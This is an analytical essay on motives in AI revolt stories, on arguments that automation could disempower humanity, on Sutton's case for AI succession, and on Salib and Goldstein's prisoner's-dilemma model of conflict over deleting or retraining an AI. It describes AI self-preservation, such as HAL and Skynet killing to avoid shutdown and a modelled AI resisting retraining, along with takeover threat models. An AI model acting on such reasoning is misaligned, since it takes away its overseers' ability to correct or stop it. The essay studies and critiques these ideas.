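# Obsolescence and Punishment in Popular Stories about Superintelligent AI

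## What the stories say and how to tell their motives apart

Popular stories about artificial intelligence (AI) often end with a machine that outgrows its makers and then discards, attacks or punishes them. After holding workshops on AI narratives in 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traced imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*. The modern machine revolt begins with Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 Czech play that appeared in English in 1923. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018), a study of AI in the popular imagination, calls it the first science fiction story to depict such a rebellion. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) brought the plot to much larger audiences.

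Judging these plots as claims about real machines requires three terms. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term refers only to the system's ability, not its goals. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. If a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list and the system deletes patients from the list, it is misaligned, but it need not be superintelligent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a risk need not involve AI, since a pandemic could also pose one.

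The terms are independent. A superintelligence might do exactly what its makers want, and a misaligned system might be too weak to threaten anyone. The stories usually combine all three and also give the machine its own reason for turning on people, which none of the definitions includes. Goode finds that in each of his main examples up to *The Matrix*, a machine becomes conscious and self-aware, then goes beyond its programming by rebelling against its creators. The machine's motive for rebelling varies a good deal between stories, as do the arguments for and against each motive.

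### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts some of the hopes and fears in them into four pairs, each consisting of a hope and a fear of how that hope could go wrong.

| Hope | Fear it can turn into |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps people alive and healthy for much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human |
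| Ease: machines take over the drudgery | Obsolescence: machines put people out of work |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people come to prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others, for example through weapons | Uprising: the machines turn on their owners |

Who has control determines which half of a pair comes about. An office worker who hands the dull part of her job to a machine enjoys ease for as long as she chooses what to hand over. If her employer makes that choice for her, the same machine puts her out of work, even though it obeys its owner perfectly. People can lose control to other people as well as to machines, and only the uprising pair requires the machine itself to disobey.

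The sample limits what anyone can conclude from the scheme. It includes novels, films, essays and policy documents, and Cave and Dihal present it as a survey of works, without claiming to cover every hope or fear. A collection like this can show that an idea recurs, but not how many people believe it or, unless its compilers chose the works at random, how common it is across all stories. The sample is also mostly Western. *Scary Robots*, in which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal later put the eight ideas to a sample of the British public, describes the scheme as an account of "Anglophone Western narratives". Goode argues that mainstream science fiction has entrenched a picture of technology as something that either serves us or enslaves us. The survey's sample cannot show whether that picture comes from thinking about machines or from one culture's habits. Answering that would take material like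 that in *Imagining AI*, a later collection introduced by Cave and Dihal, which has chapters on French, Italian and German work and discusses how Chinese and American visions of AI differ.

A more basic gap in the scheme is that it doesn't separate fears by the machine's motive. Cave and Dihal sort them by what people stand to lose, so a machine that kills out of revenge and one that kills to avoid being switched off both count as an uprising. When Cave and colleagues described uprising in their survey, they said computers might "become more powerful than us" and gave no motive. A person could agree with that while picturing a vengeful, frightened or indifferent machine.

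### Three meanings of obsolescence

Obsolescence is the hardest term in the set to define. Cave and colleagues meant it to refer mainly to jobs, but their survey item mistakenly also mentioned relationships and socialising, which belonged under alienation. A larger ambiguity remains even when the term refers only to work.

Humans are obsolete, in the strict sense, when machines do everything that people did, better or more cheaply, and nobody needs the people any longer. This might be miserable, but it does not entail violence. In the film *Her* (2013), an AI companion named Samantha outgrows the man who loves her and joins a collective of other AIs. Goode describes the man as left behind to an unremarkable life. Samantha no longer needs him, but she does him no physical harm.

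When a machine removes humans because they are unnecessary, the motive can be called "disposal". Disposal requires more than obsolescence, because leaving the humans alone must also disadvantage the machine. They might occupy land it wants, use power it wants, or get in its way. Most people own things they no longer need and feel no urge to destroy them, but popular accounts tend to skip this premise and argue only that "it will get rid of us because it no longer needs us". *Ex Machina* comes closer to disposal than *Her* does. Its robot, Ava, escapes from her maker's house and apparently leaves the young man who helped her locked inside to die. Goode calls her indifferent to his fate. On that reading, she bears him no grudge, and he is no longer useful to her.

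In other stories, the machine is the one facing obsolescence, because its owner plans to scrap it when a newer model arrives. If such a machine attacks, it does so to survive. The humans may be as useful to it as ever, so the attack is self-defence and has little to do with disposing of people it no longer needs.

### Retaliation, self-defence and punishment

Two questions separate the remaining motives. What is the machine responding to, and what does it gain by the harm?

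Retaliation, or revenge, is a response to something humans have already done to the machine, such as enslaving it. Harming them cannot undo the wrong, so a machine that acts only to retaliate gains nothing unless it values revenge itself. A story with this motive therefore rests on two strong assumptions about the machine, that it regards its treatment as a wrong and that it wants the wrongdoers to suffer for it, even if this sets back its other aims.

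In pre-emptive self-defence, the machine expects humans to switch it off or change it, so it harms them first to keep itself running. It need not resent anyone or value survival for its own sake, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. One example is Skynet, the AI system in the *Terminator* films, which Goode describes as setting out to exterminate humanity to preserve itself.

A machine punishes people for failing to do something it told them to do or believes they ought to have done. If it punishes them because it thinks they deserve it, it gains nothing further, and in that respect it resembles the avenger. It may instead punish to make its threats credible, so that everyone watching obeys. Punishing for this reason works only if the people threatened can learn of the demand and comply with it. These conditions are a problem for Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about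 a future superintelligence that punishes those who failed to help create it.

A reader can usually tell the motives apart by changing one fact in the story and asking whether the machine would still attack. A machine seeking revenge would have no reason to attack if humans had always treated it well. One acting in self-defence could leave people alone if they had lost all power to switch it off. One that punishes disobedience would have no new offences to punish if people obeyed. One that disposes of useless people would spare them if they were useful, but usefulness wouldn't protect them from a machine with any of the other motives. The test doesn't work for every story. Goode writes that HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, turns from a benign assistant into a "murderous psychopath", which describes a change of character but gives no motive for it.

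### The motives in *R.U.R.*

Čapek's play is a good case for the test because it contains both halves of the popular claim, that the machines revolt and that humans are no longer needed. The word "robot" comes from the play, and Goode notes that it derives from *robota*, forced labour. The Robots are artificial workers of living tissue, made in an island factory and sold around the world. Domin, the general manager, promises that they will end poverty and free everyone from toil. Ten years later the Robots have organised, seized the world's weapons and ships, and surrounded the factory. By the epilogue they have killed every human except Alquist, the company's builder.

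The 1923 English version of *R.U.R.*, by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, departs from the Czech. According to an online guide to the play, also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Selver merged two of the Robot characters and toned down the ending. A single line from one Robot is therefore weak evidence of what Čapek wrote, weaker than the pattern across the acts.

The Robots in *R.U.R.* revolt because they want to rule, not for revenge. In the second act Helena, Domin's wife, asks a Robot named Radius whether he hates humans and why. He doesn't complain of cruelty, but says that humans are weaker and less skilful than Robots and do nothing but give orders and talk. He wants no master, and when Helena suggests that he could be put in charge of other Robots, he replies, "I want to be master over people." The Robots' manifesto declares man an enemy and a parasite and claims that Robots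 are stronger and more intelligent. It orders them to kill everyone, spare the factories, railways and mines, and go back to work. In the epilogue Alquist asks the Robots why they destroyed humanity. One answers, "We had to become the masters," and Radius adds that history shows slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who would be human.

The Robots' stated motive is therefore domination, not retaliation, self-defence or punishment. They justify it by their contempt for idle humans, and the word "parasite" brings it close to disposal. Their treatment of Alquist also suggests domination. He is one of the factory's managers and says that he and his colleagues are to blame, so Robots seeking revenge would have good reason to kill him. Radius spares him because "he works with his hands like the Robots", and puts him to work building for them.

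The other motives appear only in traces. The Robots have a reason to act in self-defence, since the factory sends any Robot that has a fit of defiance to the stamping mill to be ground up. Radius shows fear of the mill when a scientist, Dr. Gall, examines him, but moments earlier he asked three times to be sent there, choosing destruction over service. The nearest thing to a grievance comes after the killing, when a Robot reminds Alquist that humans made Robots sterile, and even this is part of a plea for help. In the same scene, Radius threatens punishment when he demands the lost formula for making Robots and warns Alquist that silence is punishable with death. The threat fails because Helena burnt the formula before the attack, and Alquist, who never knew it, tells Radius to go ahead and kill him.

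The plot of R.U.R. makes humans obsolete without any Robot having to want it. In the first act Fabry, the chief engineer, boasts that one Robot replaces two and a half workmen and that the human machine "had to be removed sooner or later". Another manager puts the cost of a Robot's labour at three-quarters of a cent an hour. Alquist objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed, and Domin agrees but sees this as the way to paradise. By the second act the newspapers report another week without a single birth anywhere. Gall explains that so many Robots are being made that people are "becoming superfluous". The universities want production cut, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more soldiers, and manufacturers keep ordering. Humanity is therefore already dying out, because people keep buying Robots, before the Robots' manifesto reaches the island.

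Losing a job does not make anyone infertile, and Čapek offers no mechanism to connect the two. When Helena first asks why children have stopped being born, Gall says that nobody knows. His suggestion that Nature might almost have taken offence is an explanation from fable. The infertility is a symbol, unlike the economic half of the story, which is a serious argument about incentives.

The characters also disagree about what caused the revolt, and their disagreement anticipates much of the later debate. Gall blames himself because, at Helena's request, he secretly altered a few hundred Robots to make them more human. He believes they became aware of their superiority and began to hate. The later films also attribute revolt to self-awareness. Busman, the business manager, calculates that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones, too few to matter. He thinks the revolt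 was inevitable because there were so many Robots, and that demand determined how many were made. The play allows for both explanations, because Radius, who leads the attack, is one of the altered Robots but needed the support of millions of others.

When London critics focused on the Robots, Čapek replied that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots". He did not mean the play as a forecast, and Goode likewise reads it against the industrial politics of its time. As an argument about machines, the play has a flaw, which Čapek builds the epilogue on. The Robots kill humans as parasites while they still need humans to make more Robots. Eight million Robots die in the first year, the machines produce only shapeless clods, and the scientists who might have recovered the formula are dead.

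## Humans made obsolete by machines

The argument that machines will make people unnecessary is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the pseudonym Cellarius in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, Butler got *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand and had already published a dialogue about it in the same paper.

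Butler's letter applies Darwin's theory to machines. He thought that machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as living things are shaped by natural selection, and that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. By the same process, people were creating their own successors and giving them a self-regulating power that would serve them as intellect had served humanity. He predicted that humans would eventually become the inferior race and be to the machines what horses and dogs are to us.

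Butler's letter gives the machines no reason to hurt anyone. He expects them to be free of jealousy and avarice, and he thinks people may be better off domesticated, because the machines will need them for fuel, repairs and above all reproduction. (Čapek's Robots also needed people in order to reproduce, but overlooked this.) Butler concedes, however, that machines may one day reproduce by themselves, since it is in people's interest to make that possible. The machines would therefore be kind because of a need that people are working to remove. He ends, perhaps not quite seriously, by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

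### From Moravec to Harari

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec (1998) later wrote that the book had predicted that ten-thousand-dollar personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years, or about 2028.

Moravec's later book *Robot* explains how people might die out without anyone attacking them. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes the passage at length. When a land bridge joined the Americas, Moravec writes, northern placental mammals took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials. He argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people. They would compete for matter, energy and space until prices rose beyond human reach, and people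 who couldn't afford necessities would disappear. Moravec adds that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these ideas to a wider readership with his essay in the magazine *Wired*. The essay reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and he describes two cases. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society depends on the machines so much that switching them off would be suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. A ruthless elite might exterminate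 the masses, a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out, and a soft-hearted one might keep them fed and occupied with hobbies.

These cases differ in who does the harm. In the second, people dispose of other people, and the machines remain under human control. Despite his title, Joy was alarmed by a different danger. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, and that small groups could use them to cause destruction on a scale that once required a state. That danger would exist even if machines never made human workers obsolete.

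The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete with full AI and would be superseded. In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of a "useless class" of people who are unemployable as well as unemployed. He argued that modern states and economies valued ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and might stop valuing them once that need ended.

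### The steps of the argument

Most versions of the argument have four steps. Machines come to outperform people at everything, people lose their economic value, they then lose power, and whoever or whatever is in control neglects or removes them. Each step needs its own support, though writers often present all four as one continuous decline.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that many economists expect AI to affect jobs much as earlier technologies did, whereas many AI researchers expect a system that can do most cognitive tasks to replace labour quickly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls the economic effects so far disappointing outside narrow applications such as coding, but treats full automation as a serious possibility. It distinguishes between automating some essential tasks and automating all of them,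 which matters for wages. While production still needs people for some tasks, cheap machines can make the remaining human work more valuable. In a simplified model that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is right, rising pay during the early years of AI would be a poor guide to later wages.

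The third step, from losing economic value to losing power, holds only if people have power mainly because others need their work. Retired people are a counterexample. Employers don't need them, but they vote, own property and have legal claims to pensions, and politicians court them. The counterexample is limited, though, because retirees live in states that still depend on workers, who expect to retire themselves, and nobody has seen a state in which almost no one's labour matters.

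Countries that depend on oil are the closest thing to a test of this argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the danger the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse that afflicts such countries. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar comparison. A government that earns its money from oil has less reason to look after its people, and so would one that earned its money from taxing AI, so the paper recommends introducing a tax on AI before governments lose interest. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend oil money on jobs and subsidies for citizens who have little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The oil states therefore give some support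 to the third step of the argument but much less to the fourth, since people can lose political influence, or never have it, and still be well provided for.

The fourth step also assumes that supporting people costs something and that those in control care too little about them to pay. If machines made the economy enormously productive, the cost could be a tiny share of output, which is why Moravec thought taxes might keep humans "in high style". But even a small cost matters if nobody in control values human lives. Removal, like disposal in the stories, also requires that the humans be in the way.

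### What an hour of work is worth

The second step, from being outperformed to losing economic value, is a claim about prices. In a made-up example, a clerk named Ana can write either ten letters or one report in an hour, while an AI system can write either ten letters or a hundred reports with 10 cents' worth of computing power.

| | Letters | Or reports |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of Ana's work | 10 | 1 |
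| Ten cents' worth of compute | 10 | 100 |

Ana isn't better than the system at anything, but there is still a reason to hire her. If she writes the reports and the system writes the letters, they produce ten letters and one report. If they swap, they produce ten letters and a hundred reports. The gain comes from comparative advantage, which means each party does what it is relatively best at. Economists often cite it to show that people will always have something to trade.

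Comparative advantage gives Ana a job, but the price of compute limits her pay. Her employer can get the same ten letters by buying another 10 cents' worth of compute, so it has no reason to pay her more than 10 cents an hour. The 99 extra reports don't raise that limit. With compute at this price, a report costs a tenth of a cent to produce, and competition between sellers will push its price down towards that, so all 99 are worth just under 10 cents. If Ana works eight hours, she earns 80 cents, which isn't enough to live on even though the trade benefits both sides.

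The price of compute limits Ana's wage, and compute may be scarce. Suppose nobody can get more of it and customers will pay 30 cents for a report. The compute that could write Ana's ten letters could instead produce 100 reports, worth $30, so rival firms will bid its price up to $30. If customers will pay $30 for ten letters, Ana's employer can now afford to pay her nearly $30 an hour. Employers therefore gain more from leaving some work to people when the machines' other uses are more valuable.

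How long this lasts depends on supply. If compute sells for $30 and costs 10 cents to provide, companies will build more of it, and the price will fall back towards its cost. Shortages of chips, electricity or land could slow this for years. But a shortage of electricity or land would also raise Ana's heating and food bills, as in Moravec's story about robot industries, so a higher wage might not leave her better off. Ana can also charge more than the 10-cent ceiling if some customers want a letter written by a person, which compute can't supply. Her limit is then what those customers will pay.

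Wages are also only one source of income. If Ana owned data centre shares that paid her $100 a day, the fall in her wage to 80 cents a day would hardly matter. A government could achieve much the same by taxing the data centre and sending her the money. Her neighbour, who owns nothing and gets nothing from the state, would be destitute even though the economy was producing more than ever. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames the capitalist system for this, not AI. Whether people who lose their economic value can still live well depends on who owns the machines and what governments do with the proceeds, neither of which is determined by the technology.

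### Horses and gorillas

Comparisons with animals often stand in for missing steps in the argument. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in the 1980s, and the economic historian Gregory Clark developed the point in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Engines took over the work of horses, and the number of working horses collapsed. Clark observed that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Ana's 80 cents a day is likewise too low to live on. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living, and it shows that a useful creature can become too expensive to keep without anyone disliking it.

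The horse comparison is much weaker as a forecast of what happens to people. Unlike horses, people begin with all the property and all the votes, so they can own shares in the companies that make the machines and vote to tax the machines. They can also go to court, and their employers don't control how many children they have the way owners controlled horse breeding. The comparison supports the second step of the argument but provides little evidence for the third. Anyone who wants to extend it must explain how people would become as powerless as horses. Moravec's comparison with marsupials has the same weakness, which he conceded when he brought in taxes.

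The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the danger of creating something more intelligent than ourselves. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do, because people are more intelligent. Most people who clear forest for farmland have nothing against gorillas, so the comparison shows how a more capable species can ruin a less capable one through indifference. It doesn't illustrate obsolescence, because gorillas never did work that people took over.

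The comparison wrongly assumes that humans would face machines as gorillas face humans. AI developers can, to some extent, design AI systems, choose their goals, test them and shut down the unsafe ones. Gorillas never had this control over humans. The developers' advantage shrinks if the systems become too complex to check or if people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. Superior intelligence may explain how one species gains power over another, but how it uses that power depends on its values. People, for example, also fund reserves for gorillas and jail poachers.

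### Disempowerment without a motive

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the most careful attempt to connect the steps. It describes how humanity could lose control even if no AI system plots against anyone or seeks power. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests tolerably well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to miss because it has always been there.

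Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of it for over a century. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she has money to spend because she is paid for her own work. If AI does the work instead, households lose their wages, and producers have less reason to make what households want.

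Competition drives firms to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human oversight falls behind one that lets AI make decisions faster. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions that don't apply to software. The expectation of automation also speeds it up, because fewer people train for a profession they think will soon be automated, which gives firms more reason to automate it.

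As institutions need people less, people lose their means of influencing them. A strike doesn't threaten a company that can replace the strikers with software. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and a state with automated police and soldiers no longer has to worry about police and soldiers refusing orders. Culture also loses a check on harmful ideologies, because those that destroyed their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed people.

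Repairing one institution can also weaken another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and give it as their main reason for doubting that redistribution is enough.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of an economy that increasingly serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that humans need. Either could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asked. The scenario is close to Kaczynski's first case, but with an economic explanation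 for why people would keep handing over decisions. The result is neglect, which could lead to extinction without anyone choosing it.

The most direct objection concerns ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, accepts that wages may disappear but disputes that AI systems would end up with the money. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can make more compute until competition drives those wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. The abundance of compute that ruins Ana would also keep the machines poor. On this view, a small group of people would probably become extremely powerful, because only a small fraction of humans own much capital. That would be terrible for many people, but it wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole.

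The notes ask how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were honest and obedient. They would have superintelligent advisers warning them of the danger, and few enough rivals to make a deal. The author guesses, without calculating it, that a future in which everyone loses power despite such obedient AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes also say that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might improve them.

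Part of the reply is that good advice doesn't remove a conflict. In the online discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the paper's authors imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that represents it faithfully. The diplomats might end the race, or they might only pursue it with cleverer strategies. The author is uncertain and thinks much depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes more intelligent at once, which nobody has yet been able to test. This position is weaker than the paper's confident account of competitive pressure might suggest, and for now I think the case for concentrated human power is stronger than the case for universal disempowerment.

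Other critics doubt that people would put up with it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and for treating the public as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, which makes a single worldwide slide less plausible. The European Union, he suggests, may be better placed than the United States to absorb job losses. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, notes that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and could direct aid to those who lose their jobs.

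These objections make a smooth decline unlikely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers could strike because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when that is no longer true. Voting is a better safeguard, provided people use it early, while governments still depend on their work and taxes.

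### Those who welcome successors

Some writers accept that machines will replace us and think we should be glad. Moravec described his postbiological future as something other than oblivion, and the title of his book, *Mind Children*, presents the machines as our offspring. This view is unusual in its indifference to biology, which Brad Leithauser captured in the title of his review of the book, *No Loyalty to DNA*. If what matters is that intelligence continues, it makes little difference whether the next generation is biological.

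Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a prominent current defender of this view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI or to technologically augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation directs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should take pride in this as a transition from life that copies itself to life that is designed. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton said that if AI is the next step in the universe's development, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

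Sutton's argument depends most on the last of its four steps, but he gives little support for it. Among people, the most intelligent don't reliably hold the most power, since wealth, law, numbers and force also count. The gap between people and a superintelligence could be so large that these stop mattering, but Sutton needs to show that. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good, and people could still have reason to delay it, as they do with death.

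Patel accepted all four steps but objected to the celebration. He said that calling AI systems our descendants doesn't settle whether to trust them, because the Nazis were human too, and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be like them. He suggested treating AI as parents treat children, by teaching it honesty and integrity without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach. He said the present state of the world is bad enough to make him open to change, and warned against feeling entitled to control the future just because we were here first.

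Sutton did agree that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If consent matters, people are entitled to refuse to be replaced, but their refusal makes no difference if succession will happen whatever they want. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, describes an event where Sutton also cautioned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, suggesting that they might eventually assert their place as our successors. This makes his argument depend on how machines respond to their treatment by people, as well as on human obsolescence.

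## Machines that retaliate

Sutton warns against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, drawing on an idea familiar from fiction that machines will one day turn on people who treat them badly. But few of the best-known stories are about retaliation in the strict sense, because most of their machines are trying to prevent something.

### Four machines and their reasons

The clearest avenger is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). Built to fight a world war, it became conscious, killed almost everyone, and has spent 109 years torturing the last five people alive. Ted, one of the five, explains that AM's makers gave it a mind but no way to use it. AM can't go anywhere or make a life for itself, and it hates humanity for this. The prisoners pose no threat to AM, and its only use for them is to make them suffer. When Ted and another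 prisoner kill the others out of mercy, AM turns Ted into a shapeless creature that can't kill itself.

HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, has no such grievance. As The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence talks (and talks)* retells the film, HAL alone knows the purpose of the mission to Jupiter. It makes a mistake, blames human error, and discovers that the astronauts plan to disconnect it. It then kills all but one of the crew to survive and complete the mission. The Conversation traces the killings to a "bad story" HAL tells itself, that the crew could compromise the mission. HAL may be wrong about that, but the astronauts do mean to switch it off, and it would have had little reason to hurt them if they had overlooked its mistake.

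Skynet has a simpler reason in *Terminator 2* (1991). It becomes self-aware, its operators try to switch it off, and it launches nuclear missiles. The Greek news site topontiki.gr points out that Skynet concludes people threaten its existence, but doesn't hate them. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future says only that the machine came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. That film doesn't mention the attempt to switch it off.

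"The Second Renaissance", a two-part animated film in *The Animatrix* (2003), gives the machines of *The Matrix* a history of mistreatment. A household robot kills the owner who wants to scrap it and tells the court that it did not want to die. Governments respond by destroying robots in large numbers and killing some of the people who march in support of the robots. The surviving machines set up their own country, Zero One, sell its products to the world, and ask to join the United Nations, which refuses. When human industry can't compete, governments blockade Zero One and then bomb it. The machines win the war and use people as a source of energy.

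Mistreatment sets off these events, but the machines try leaving and trading before they fight, and even the first killing is in self-defence. The clearest act of revenge comes at the end, when the machines' envoy accepts humanity's surrender and then blows up the assembly.

Isaac Asimov had lost patience with stories of machine revolts long before these appeared. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex", which Goode describes as the fear that machines may develop independently of human intent and cause unforeseen disasters despite careful safeguards. Asimov objected to stories that treated knowledge as a crime and the monster as its punishment. He argued that people would build safeguards into robots, just as they put hilts on knives and insulation on wires. The robots in his own stories must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and may protect themselves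 only when this conflicts with neither duty, so a HAL built to these rules would have let the astronauts disconnect it.

Asimov's objection is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligent machines will naturally revolt. But it assumes that engineers know how to install the safeguards, and many of his own plots depend on the rules producing unexpected results. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, write in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that no one today can reliably ensure that AI systems seek the goals humans want.

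### The argument for revenge

Someone who expects a real machine to behave like AM needs four premises:

1. People can wrong a machine.
2. The machine resents the wrong.
3. It holds all humans responsible.
4. It considers revenge worth the cost.

People can wrong a machine only if its life can go well or badly in a way that matters morally. Salib and Goldstein report that some philosophers think consciousness is enough for this, some also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and others look to whether a being has goals. The science of consciousness is also unsettled, with theories ranging from those based on how information flows through a mind to those that call consciousness an illusion. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, cites estimates of at least a 4.5 per cent chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50 per cent chance that it will exist by 2050. But even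 if people cannot wrong a machine, it could mistakenly believe they had and take revenge, as people sometimes do over imagined wrongs.

Resentment involves a judgement that someone has done wrong and a tendency to punish them for it. A system could have both without feeling anything, though resentment seems to require consciousness if it is essentially a feeling. If a care-home robot recorded every insult and brought the offender's meals late, residents would have good reason to call it resentful, and the meals would be late whether or not it felt angry. Predicting whether a machine is dangerous therefore doesn't require knowing whether it is conscious.

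Suffering isn't sufficient for retaliation either. A caged hen can suffer without planning anything against the farmer. People probably resent mistreatment because their ancestors lived in groups where those who tolerated it were mistreated more. A machine has no such ancestry, so it would have to acquire this tendency another way, perhaps by learning from human writing, which is full of grudges. That is possible, but the tendency would come from how people trained the machine rather than from its intelligence.

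Blaming all humans is harder to justify. Most people have no say in how an AI company treats its systems. Nothing in Ellison's story suggests that AM's prisoners built it, and some of the people in "The Second Renaissance" die defending the robots. Benefiting from a wrong without knowing about it is much less serious than committing it, even if everyone who benefits from a machine's labour shares some of the blame. A superintelligence should also be better than people at telling culprits from bystanders, but the plot only works if the machine is brilliant at strategy and bad at judging who is to blame.

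Salib and Goldstein suggest a better reason than revenge for an AI to fight everyone, namely self-defence. The police, the government and much of the public would probably help an owner regain control of an AI that resisted, so the AI might treat all of them as threats.

Revenge also has to be worth the losses and risks it brings. Among people it can be useful because it teaches others not to repeat the offence, but that benefit disappears if the avenger kills everyone who might learn the lesson. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an AI that killed only the chief executive who tried to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group. A war would use up resources and might end with the AI's destruction. Only a machine that wanted revenge as badly as AM does would accept these losses and risks, and anyone who predicts this of a real system needs to explain how it came to want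 revenge that badly.

### A conflict that needs no resentment

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AI could end up at war without any of these premises. The AI in their model need not be conscious or hate anyone. It has goals that conflict with people's, can reason about what people will do, and has moderate power, meaning it could win a fight but can't be sure of winning without serious losses.

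The conflict begins with ownership, because the law treats an AI system as property that its owner may delete or retrain at will. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent is much more valuable, so the owner has a strong incentive to switch. The AI can't achieve its goals if it is deleted or given new ones, so it has a strong incentive to resist.

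Each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it includes anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. Both sides have reason to make the attack permanent, since a surviving enemy could strike back. Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
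|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

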